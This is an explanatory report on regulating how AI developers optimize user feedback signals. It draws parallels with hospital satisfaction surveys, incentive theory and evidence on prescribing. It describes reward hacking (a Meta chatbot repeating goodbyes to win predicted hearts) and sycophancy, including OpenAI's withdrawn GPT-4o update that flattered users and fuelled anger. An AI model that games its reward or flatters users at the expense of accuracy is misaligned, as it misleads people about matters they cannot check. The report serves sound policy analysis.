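# Governing Which User Feedback Signals AI Developers May Optimize

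## What user feedback signals are and how they become targets

A user feedback signal is a record of how a person responded to a product or service, used to judge or change it. Hospitals collect these signals through patient surveys, and AI chatbot developers collect them through thumbs-up buttons, emoji reactions and logs of who comes back the next day. Businesses can use the signals to help find out what went wrong, but they can also turn them into targets. A US hospital earns more when its survey scores rise, and a developer can train a chatbot to produce the kind of answer people click on. The policy question is whether anyone should limit how businesses use these signals.

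The argument against restricting businesses is that users know what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Meta, argues that the expert graders who usually score chatbot answers follow guidelines that may not match what everyday users care about. The opposing worry is that people sometimes like what is bad for them, or cannot tell whether it is bad. A chatbot user may be happiest with an answer that agrees with them, just as a patient may be happiest with a doctor who prescribes on request.

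### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit signals are the ones a user gives on purpose: a star rating, a thumbs-down, a vote between two answers side by side, a completed hospital questionnaire. Implicit signals come from behaviour that had some other purpose. For chatbots, Han and colleagues mention whether the user carries on the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the person returns the following day. (They call Meta's heart reaction implicit too, but a user has to press and hold a message and then pick the heart, which is about as deliberate as a click gets.)

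Explicit feedback is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On Meta's chatbot, roughly one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they poorly represent the chatbot's full range of uses. Asking for ratings more often can make users less satisfied, according to earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues.

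Implicit signals appeal to developers because every user produces them. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid online workers question chatbots about topics they knew little about. Software tracked the workers' mouse movements and, with their consent, used a webcam to track their gaze. A model given only the text picked the answer the worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data, partly because people need the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

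It is less clear how much such data improves a chatbot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chatbot logs for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of those messages helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Behaviour is also harder to interpret than a click. People may return to a service because it worked or because their problem never went away, and the log looks the same in both cases. A chatbot developer counts a returning user as a success, but Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, penalizes hospitals for excess readmissions. It cuts their payments, according to the *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that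 runs the program.

### From a click to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: imitating good examples, learning from human preferences, and learning from tasks whose answers a program can verify. User feedback usually enters through human preferences.

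The main technique is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. The score that training increases is called the reward signal. Training requires scores for an enormous number of new responses that no user has seen, so developers use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how a person would have judged each response.

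Han and colleagues give an unusually full account of how Meta turned a feedback signal into a target. Meta first looked for a signal that was plentiful, had an obvious meaning and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which it measured by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. After controls for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day, a rise of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Meta chose hearts, an explicit signal, in good part because they predicted retention, an implicit one.

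Then came the reward model. The team assembled a million logged responses, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation and a label *y*, which was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They oversampled the hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They trained a fairly small language model to output *p*, the probability of a heart, by minimizing the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions:

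−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a response that received a heart, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A response without a heart is labeled zero, even though most people who are content with an answer press nothing. Given one response with a heart and one without, the trained model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

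During reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the team used the highest-scoring one to update it. They repeated this for around 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No users took part at this stage. Training maximized predicted hearts, so an answer that scored well by mistake influenced the chatbot as much as one that users would have liked.

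### Weighing one reward against another

User approval is rarely the only reward signal. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. In the simplest scheme the developer multiplies each score *r* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

Meta's team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. (Their arrangement was a little messier than the formula, since each reward had its own set of prompts.)

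A hypothetical example shows how the weight on predicted hearts can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a blunt, accurate answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts, a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8, and the two are equally safe. With the weight on helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety left out of the totals, the blunt answer wins by 0.56 to 0.49 when hearts have no weight. It still wins at a weight of 0.1, by 0.58 to 0.57, but at 0.3 it loses, 0.62 to 0.73. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the fawning ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. It said that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. A law requiring developers to include a safety reward would therefore accomplish little if it ignored the weights.

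### Proxies, reward hacking and sycophancy

A heart is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to optimize true satisfaction. But a click may not reflect satisfaction, and a satisfied user may not have been well served. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. More data would improve predictions of hearts but would not make anyone surer that an answer was true.

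Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. For example, people tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and in Meta's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot version that weighted hearts most heavily began saying goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

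Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's description of its own case also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Sycophancy is often a form of reward hacking, but each can occur without the other. A model that repeats goodbyes because they earn reward is reward hacking without flattering anyone. When users sincerely prefer the flattering answer, a reward model that predicts their clicks perfectly will still score it higher, so better prediction does not prevent this kind of sycophancy.

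### A patient survey with money attached

Medicine has a longer record of attaching consequences to this kind of signal. The standard US survey of hospital patients is the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), hospitals or their contractors put 32 questions to a random sample of adult inpatients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, and the answers yield 11 published measures, such as communication with nurses and cleanliness. CMS adjusts the results for differences among patients, which a raw count of thumbs does not do. Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program (Hospital VBP) withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments each year and redistributes the full amount according to quality scores. A quarter of each score comes from the survey, so roughly half of one percent of base payments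 depends on patients' answers. As with Meta's labels, each answer counts fully or not at all. According to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), the survey score depends on the share of patients who choose the most positive answer, so "usually" earns a hospital no more than "never".

### Five uses of the same signal

Whoever holds such data can do five different things with it, and a rule may permit some of them and forbid others.

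The mildest use of feedback is private monitoring. CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that hospitals collected satisfaction data for internal use long before the national survey. They may still add up to 12 questions of their own, and CMS never receives the answers. OpenAI similarly monitors thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage after a launch. It finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason not to forbid collection altogether.

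Public reporting lets customers and rivals see the figures. CMS has published HCAHPS results since 2008, though with a long delay. According to CMS's *What's New* (2026), the scores it posted in November 2026 cover surveys from 2025. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is LM Arena, a website where visitors see two models answer the same question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by those votes.

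A developer can also use feedback to decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI does this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare how the users behave, including their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta can make a similar comparison with its reward model before any user sees the new version. Across ten past versions, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the later change in hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the model to block releases that would lose hearts, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

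The fourth use is payment, and Hospital VBP is the standard example. The fifth is training, as with Meta's hearts and GPT-4o. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT offered users head-to-head choices between answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the preferences those choices revealed.

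These uses overlap. In the memo at the centre of that report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example, so a public ranking had become a goal for training. Release decisions can also optimize for user feedback, though less strongly than training does. A developer that isn't allowed to train on thumbs ratings could still build twenty candidate models and release the one with the most thumbs-up.

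Still, regulators can separate the uses, and CMS routinely does. Only six dimensions of the survey count toward payment in fiscal 2027, fewer than CMS publishes. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) dates that fiscal year from October 2026 to September 2027. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) recounts that the agency dropped the scores for the disputed pain questions from the payment formula before it changed the survey.

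An objective rule governs what developers may train or select an AI system to maximize, while an output rule governs what the system may say or do, regardless of how developers trained it. "Do not train on thumbs-up clicks" is an objective rule, and "do not encourage a user's delusions" is an output rule. A developer could break either of these rules while obeying the other.

### What regulators and standards bodies can each do

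A standards body can define a signal, specify how to sample and adjust it, and publish a test that every firm runs the same way. It normally cannot make anyone comply unless a law or contract adopts the standard. A regulator can order disclosure, forbid a use, inspect records and impose penalties.

HCAHPS is a rough example of this division of labour, although both parties are federal agencies. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality worked with CMS from 2002 to develop and test the survey through patient interviews, consumer focus groups and a pilot in three states. CMS sets the rules for using the survey. It approves the firms that administer it, and a hospital that fails to submit required quality data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, regardless of how good its care is. CMS can also introduce the uses of a measure one at a time. A new measure of readmissions after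 sepsis will first affect payments in fiscal 2030, after hospitals have received two years of confidential reports estimating its effect on their income.

Legal requirements matter a good deal for access to data. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that when he co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, social media companies were starting to let outside researchers see internal data. No US law required this, and the companies could withdraw access at any time. A voluntary standard on feedback signals would have the same weakness, because only the developer holds the click logs, reward weights and A/B results that an outsider would need to check compliance.

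## Theory: when rewarding satisfaction lowers quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of the side effects of performance rewards. In the model, a principal wants work done, and the agent who does it has more than one thing to attend to. The paper's main example is schoolteachers. Critics fear that if a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, they will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The bonus changes how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

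### A measured task and an unmeasured one

Suppose the agent puts effort *e*₁ into a task the principal can measure and *e*₂ into one the principal can't. The principal gains *B*(*e*₁, *e*₂), and the effort costs the agent *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂). The principal sees only a noisy reading of the first task, and pays a fixed sum *b* plus a rate *a* for each unit of that reading:

*x* = *e*₁ + error, and pay = *ax* + *b*

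The agent works at each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns. Extra effort on the unmeasured task earns nothing, but the agent may still do some of it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. A higher *a* raises *e*₁. If the two tasks compete for the same time or energy, it also lowers *e*₂. The best rate for the principal is

*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *ρσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

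*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other. The denominator lowers the rate when the reading is noisy (*σ*² is the variance of the error) and the agent dislikes risk (*ρ* measures how much). A chatbot has no income at risk, so for AI one can set *ρ* to zero, which leaves only the numerator.

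The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is no noise and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks don't compete, the best rate is 1. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured effort, the best rate is 0.4, so the principal should still reward the measured task, but at less than half its value. If it displaces a full unit, the best rate is zero.

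Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best in one special case. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder can shift time freely between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless without them, any bonus for punctuality does more harm than good. In patient surveys, by contrast, courtesy is one of the easier things to ask about. Few real jobs meet these strict assumptions, and a weak reward is a more common prescription than no reward.

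If *C*₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best rate goes up instead. A doctor who listens closely may both please the patient and reach a better diagnosis. This is a decent argument for paying hospitals for good communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest. By that logic, a hospital could tie its cleaning contractor's fee to survey answers about cleanliness without affecting how doctors prescribe.

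### The same model applied to AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the AI model as the agent. It has a limited budget of computation to spread across different qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and pleasantness. Let *v* be what a quality is truly worth to the developer and *w* the weight that the reward signal gives it. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang then calculate a distortion index for each quality:

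*D* = *λw*/*v* + (1 − *λ*)

A quality that the reward leaves out has *w* = 0 and so the lowest possible index. But a developer can measure a quality and still end up with too little of it. Suppose accuracy and satisfaction are each worth 1, but raters struggle to tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, so the reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and satisfaction 1.5. With *λ* at 0.5, the index is 0.75 for accuracy and 1.25 for satisfaction. Because the budget is fixed, the extra effort on satisfaction comes out of accuracy.

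Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable whenever a reward measures only some of the qualities that matter. This claim is narrow because their proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that divides its effort perfectly, which no developer has. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks could fall short of that ideal and still be more accurate than before, especially if users mark down the errors they notice. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on a measured quality can improve unmeasured ones, as when better reasoning improves both coherence and accuracy.

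### Services that buyers cannot judge

Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of quality for many products but a poor one for credence goods, which Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers can judge some goods before they pay and others after they use them, but they can't fully judge a credence good even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver can tell whether the car now runs but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

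An expert who knows more than the customer can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or charge for work that was never done. Satisfaction scores are much better at detecting undertreatment than the other two, because an undertreated customer still has the original problem, while an overtreated customer no longer has it and may well give a high score. This is the theoretical reason to suspect that patient surveys encourage opioid prescribing, since patients know that their pain has gone but not whether a milder drug would have been enough.

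Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with overtreatment of patients who can't judge whether they need an operation, although doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways unrelated to expertise.

People now ask chatbots the same kinds of questions. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) counts medical, financial and legal advice among the credence goods markets that generative AI is entering. Much chatbot use falls outside this category. For example, users can tell whether a joke is funny. Other answers can be checked only in part, as when a user sees that code runs but misses a security hole in it. What users can check also depends on their expertise. A pharmacist can check an answer about drug doses that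 most people would have to take on trust.

The textbook remedy is to let the expert earn the same profit on every treatment, so that lying brings no gain. A satisfaction bonus can make lying profitable again if patients give higher scores when they get a drug than when they are told why they shouldn't have it.

Competition may help, but economists disagree about how much. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions. These include that customers are alike and can either verify which treatment they received or have legal protection against an inadequate one. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) studies customers who differ in patience and in how burdensome they find shopping around, and finds no equilibrium free of fraud. So competition among chatbot companies for users does little to guarantee that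 their advice is sound.

### Goodhart's law

People usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

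- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the highest scores also means picking lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
- **Extremal.** Optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A reward model trained on mildly warm answers might give its highest score to a gushing one unlike anything users have rated.
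- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, and raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. The goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned to repeat fit this description, since adding a goodbye doesn't make a chat pleasant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
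- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The damage from optimizing a proxy depends heavily on the size of its worst errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But when enormous errors are common enough relative to enormous differences in true quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the best-scoring options, even if the proxy is usually right.

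For sycophancy there is a more exact result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard description of what reward training does to the probability *P* of each possible answer:

new *P* ∝ old *P* × e^(*βR*)

*R* is the answer's reward, ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* is how hard the developer trains. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Meta used, means a larger *β*. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(*βR*) than correcting ones. With light training, whichever group has the higher average reward becomes more common.

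In an invented example, a chatbot endorses users' mistakes 20% of the time, every endorsement has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0, and *β* is 1. Training raises the rate to about 40%. If the rewards are swapped, the rate falls to about 8%, so training on approval can make a chatbot less sycophantic when people like being corrected. The result also depends on the starting rate. With the original rewards, a chatbot that started at 1% would rise to just under 3%. Under heavy training, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, so real training may depart from these figures.

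### An invented example: 100 conversations

Suppose 100 people each have one conversation with a chatbot. In 90 of the conversations, the answer the user likes best is also the most useful, and optimizing for approval gives each user 1 unit of benefit. In the other 10, the user likes a bad answer best, such as reassurance about a symptom that needed a doctor, and optimizing for approval does each user 5 units of harm.

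The gains come to 90 and the losses to 50, so total benefit rises by 40, or 0.4 per conversation. Approval may well be up in all 100. The new version would therefore win an A/B test that tracked average benefit or average approval, even though it left ten people worse off. Total benefit would fall only if each bad conversation lowered benefit by more than 9 units or, at 5 units each, if more than one conversation in six went badly.

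Whether the gains justify the losses is partly an ethical question. Slightly better recipes for five people don't obviously make up for one person's untreated illness.

A complete ban on optimizing for approval would protect the ten people but give up the 90 units. Excluding only the harmful conversations would be better, but someone has to recognize them in advance. Suppose a filter catches 8 of the 10 harmful conversations and also excludes 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The remaining harmless conversations gain 81 units and the two harmful ones it misses lose 10, for a net gain of 71. That is better than either a ban or no rule, though two people are still harmed.

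### When theory predicts no harm

If users can judge an answer for themselves, their approval measures most of what matters, so there is little reason to expect rewarding approval to lower quality.

It also helps if feedback comes after the consequences. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, before acting on it. The hospital survey comes days or weeks after discharge, long enough for patients to learn whether the pain stopped but perhaps not whether the prescription was a mistake.

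Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, examine an expert whose pay can depend on the customer's own report of whether a cheap treatment worked. If it fails, an expensive treatment follows. They prove that a well-designed contract achieves the best possible outcome when the delay does not harm the customer, or when one expert diagnoses and another treats. If the delay does harm the customer, the contract can fall short of that outcome. Low pay after a failed treatment encourages careful diagnosis, but it also gives the customer a reason to falsely report failure and pay less. The result offers some reassurance about subjective feedback, although the payments in these contracts cover the whole course of treatment and differ greatly from a flat bonus for good ratings.

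A second signal can make up for what the first one misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. A developer could similarly reward tested accuracy alongside approval, with enough weight to matter. Rewarding return visits alongside thumbs-up clicks would help much less, since a user who can't spot a wrong answer may like it and come back.

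### What the evidence can test

If credence goods are the problem, harm should be concentrated in matters that users can't judge. The theory would fit a chatbot that got worse at medical advice but not at jokes, and an equal decline in both would count against it. In hospitals, errors should more often be overtreatment than undertreatment, and should grow with the money at stake. If a survey question caused some of the prescribing, removing its effect on payment should reduce prescribing, other things being equal.

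Giving approval more weight in a chatbot's reward should eventually reduce accuracy unless the developer rewards accuracy too. Quality might improve at first, so an experiment that tries only a light weight could miss the decline. Adding an accuracy test to the reward should reduce the harm more than adding another measure of approval.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent judges, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. This conjecture applies to thumbs-up clicks, which come from the person who asked. Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model more tools will make it neglect unmeasured qualities further, because the ways tools can interact multiply faster than developers can test them.

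Researchers cannot rule out a case like the 100-conversation example by measuring only average benefit. They would also have to break the results down by type of conversation and look at the worst outcomes separately.

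## Patient data and clinicians' reports on satisfaction and prescribing

Prescription drugs are a good place to look for the harm that credence-goods theory predicts. Most coughs clear up without antibiotics, so a patient who takes them will usually get better anyway and may well credit the drug.

People who worry about patient surveys usually reason that prescriptions please patients, that doctors know this, and that doctors who earn more for pleasing patients will therefore prescribe more. That argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

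- Drugs raise satisfaction. Researchers can test this by comparing the ratings of patients who did and did not receive them.
- Clinicians believe that drugs raise satisfaction. Researchers can find this out by asking them.
- Paying for satisfaction changes what clinicians prescribe. Testing this requires a comparison of prescribing with and without the payment.

Surveys of patients and clinicians can't settle the claim about payment by themselves, because doctors could be wrong about what patients like, or right but not influenced by a small bonus.

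### Satisfied patients, drug spending and deaths

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who took part in a national survey between 2000 and 2007. In their first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score, divided participants into four groups by that score, and examined each group's outcomes the following year.

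The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 9.1% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 2.3% to 16.4%. The most satisfied quarter also spent 8.8% more on health care overall and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Fenton and colleagues also had data on deaths among 36,428 of the participants over an average of 3.9 years. In that group, the most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). All these figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care.

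The result on deaths is striking, but it is weak evidence about prescribing. None of the five questions mentioned drugs, and total drug spending includes necessary drugs such as insulin as well as unnecessary ones. Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more optional care and suffer from its side effects, but they had no data on which care was optional.

Illness could also explain the pattern. Seriously ill patients are more likely to die, and they may also rate their doctors highly because they see them often and get a lot of attention. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reported that the most satisfied patients were in better health on average by their own account, and that the extra risk of death rose to 44% after excluding people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. This is a decent reply, though their list of eight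 chronic diseases did not include cancer. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used data on 10,157 adults from the 2010–2011 round of the same national survey, also reports that people who spent more on care were more satisfied. People in better health were more satisfied too. But this round has the same weakness as the first, because each person supplies both the rating and the spending.

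In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by taking the ratings and the treatment records from different patients of the same clinician. They used Medicare claims from the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians to estimate how much wasteful care each clinician's patients received, such as prostate cancer tests for men of 75 and over or early scans for ordinary back pain. They compared these estimates with ratings from a much smaller sample of the same clinicians' other patients. In this design, ill or appreciative patients who get more care and give higher ratings can't create a link between wasteful care and ratings, unless such patients gather at particular practices.

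Sanghavi and colleagues sorted the clinicians into ten groups by how wasteful their care was. On five of the six measures of patient experience, no two groups differed by more than 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. On the sixth, waiting time, the group with the most wasteful care scored 0.448 points lower than the group with the least.

This is good evidence that doctors can't raise their average rating much by ordering useless tests. It is weaker evidence about how the tests affect ratings from the patients who get them. Suppose a scan raises a patient's rating by a full point, and the most wasteful doctors scan five more patients in every hundred. Their average would rise by only 0.05 points, which is within the range that Sanghavi and colleagues observed. But payment schemes reward averages, so the small change in the average is what matters to a doctor tempted to order scans for the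 bonus. The eight services in the study were all tests, scans or spinal injections, so it doesn't show whether prescriptions affect ratings.

### When the doctor refuses a request

Averages can also hide what happens when a doctor refuses a patient's request. Jerant, Fenton's co-author, later led a study that examined this directly in 1,319 clinic visits. According to I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians, patients made at least one request in 68% of the visits, and clinicians granted 1,441 of 1,691 requests, or 85%.

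Jerant and colleagues ranked visits by percentile of patient satisfaction with the clinician. Visits in which the clinician refused a referral ranked about 20 percentile points lower than visits in which the clinician granted one. The gap was also about 20 points for new drugs other than painkillers and antibiotics, about 11 for pain medication, and about 9 for laboratory tests. Refusing antibiotics made no clear difference.

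The researchers adjusted for patients' personality and how much they worried about their health. This partly answers the objection that people who make unreasonable requests are hard to please anyway. But clinicians refused only 250 requests, spread over seven types, so each estimate is based on few refusals. The figures also combine curt refusals with carefully explained ones. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients stayed satisfied without getting what they asked for if the doctor dealt with their concerns. Such conversations take longer, which is a problem in a busy clinic.

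This is the most direct support in the patient data for the claim that drugs raise satisfaction, but it covers only drugs that patients asked for. It doesn't show that offering opioids would please patients who never mentioned them.

### Opioids after surgery and in the emergency room

Lee and colleagues (JAMA, 2017) compared 47 hospitals in Michigan. They added up the opioids that 31,481 surgical patients collected from pharmacies in the 30 days after leaving hospital between 2012 and 2014. They also looked at each hospital's HCAHPS pain score, the percentage of patients who said that staff had "always" controlled their pain well.

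AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that the nine lowest-prescribing hospitals averaged under 356 oral morphine equivalents per patient (a unit that puts different opioids on one scale) and the nine highest over 465. The pain score was 69.5 in the lowest-prescribing fifth of hospitals and 69.1 in the highest. Adjusting for patient mix and earlier opioid use did not reveal a difference either. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, gives confidence intervals of 66.7 to 71.7 and 67.2 to 71.4. With so few hospitals in each group, the true scores could still differ by about three points in either direction.

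A more basic problem is that the study's two measurements don't match very well. HCAHPS asked about pain during the hospital stay, while the researchers counted opioids that patients collected afterwards. The pain scores also cover a hospital's patients generally, including those who had no surgery, while the prescribing data come from a single insurer. Lee and colleagues therefore show that hospitals which sent patients home with fewer opioids did not have worse scores, but not how an individual patient reacts when a nurse offers a milder drug.

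AJMC cites a study in which surgical patients took only 28% of the pills their doctors prescribed. Many could therefore have managed with fewer, so smaller prescriptions might not upset them. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* reports unchanged satisfaction scores after one institution cut its prescriptions.

Patients may arrive at an emergency room in pain and receive opioids on the spot. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* (Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) covers 15,895 visits to a children's emergency department in California. Parents counted as satisfied if they rated the department 9 or 10 out of 10. Staff had given opioids to 786 of the children. After adjustment for pain, diagnosis and other differences, the parents of these children were more likely to be satisfied, while milder painkillers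 made no detectable difference.

The pattern reversed for older teenagers in mild pain. The least satisfied parents were those whose 17-year-olds had received an opioid for mild pain. Their predicted chance of giving a top rating was 84%, compared with 92% when a 17-year-old received an opioid for severe pain. Donaldson and colleagues suspect that these parents feared addiction, but did not ask them. If they are right, publicity about a drug's dangers can change which prescribing decisions get high satisfaction scores. The evidence comes from one hospital, and only 29% of the parents who opened the survey finished it.

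### Antibiotics for coughs and colds

Researchers have studied antibiotic prescribing more than opioid prescribing, partly because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for infections that the drugs barely affect. The findings look contradictory at first.

Several studies found that patients were more satisfied where doctors prescribed more. Ashworth and colleagues (2016) compared thousands of general practices in England. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics than average scored only 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower on satisfaction with its doctors, but that was enough to drop it three to six percentiles in the national ranking. A payment scheme based on rank could therefore make a small difference matter. O'Connor, O'Doherty and colleagues (2018) reviewed 139 papers, including Ashworth's, in *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, and accepted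 that cautious prescribing may somewhat lower a practice's patient satisfaction. Still, practices that prescribe little may also differ from others in other ways that affect satisfaction.

Martinez and colleagues (2018) analyzed data on individual patients from American telemedicine consultations for respiratory infections. About 91% of patients who received an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 73% of those who received no prescription. Among patients who received some other drug, 86% gave five stars, so most of the gain seems to come from getting any prescription at all.

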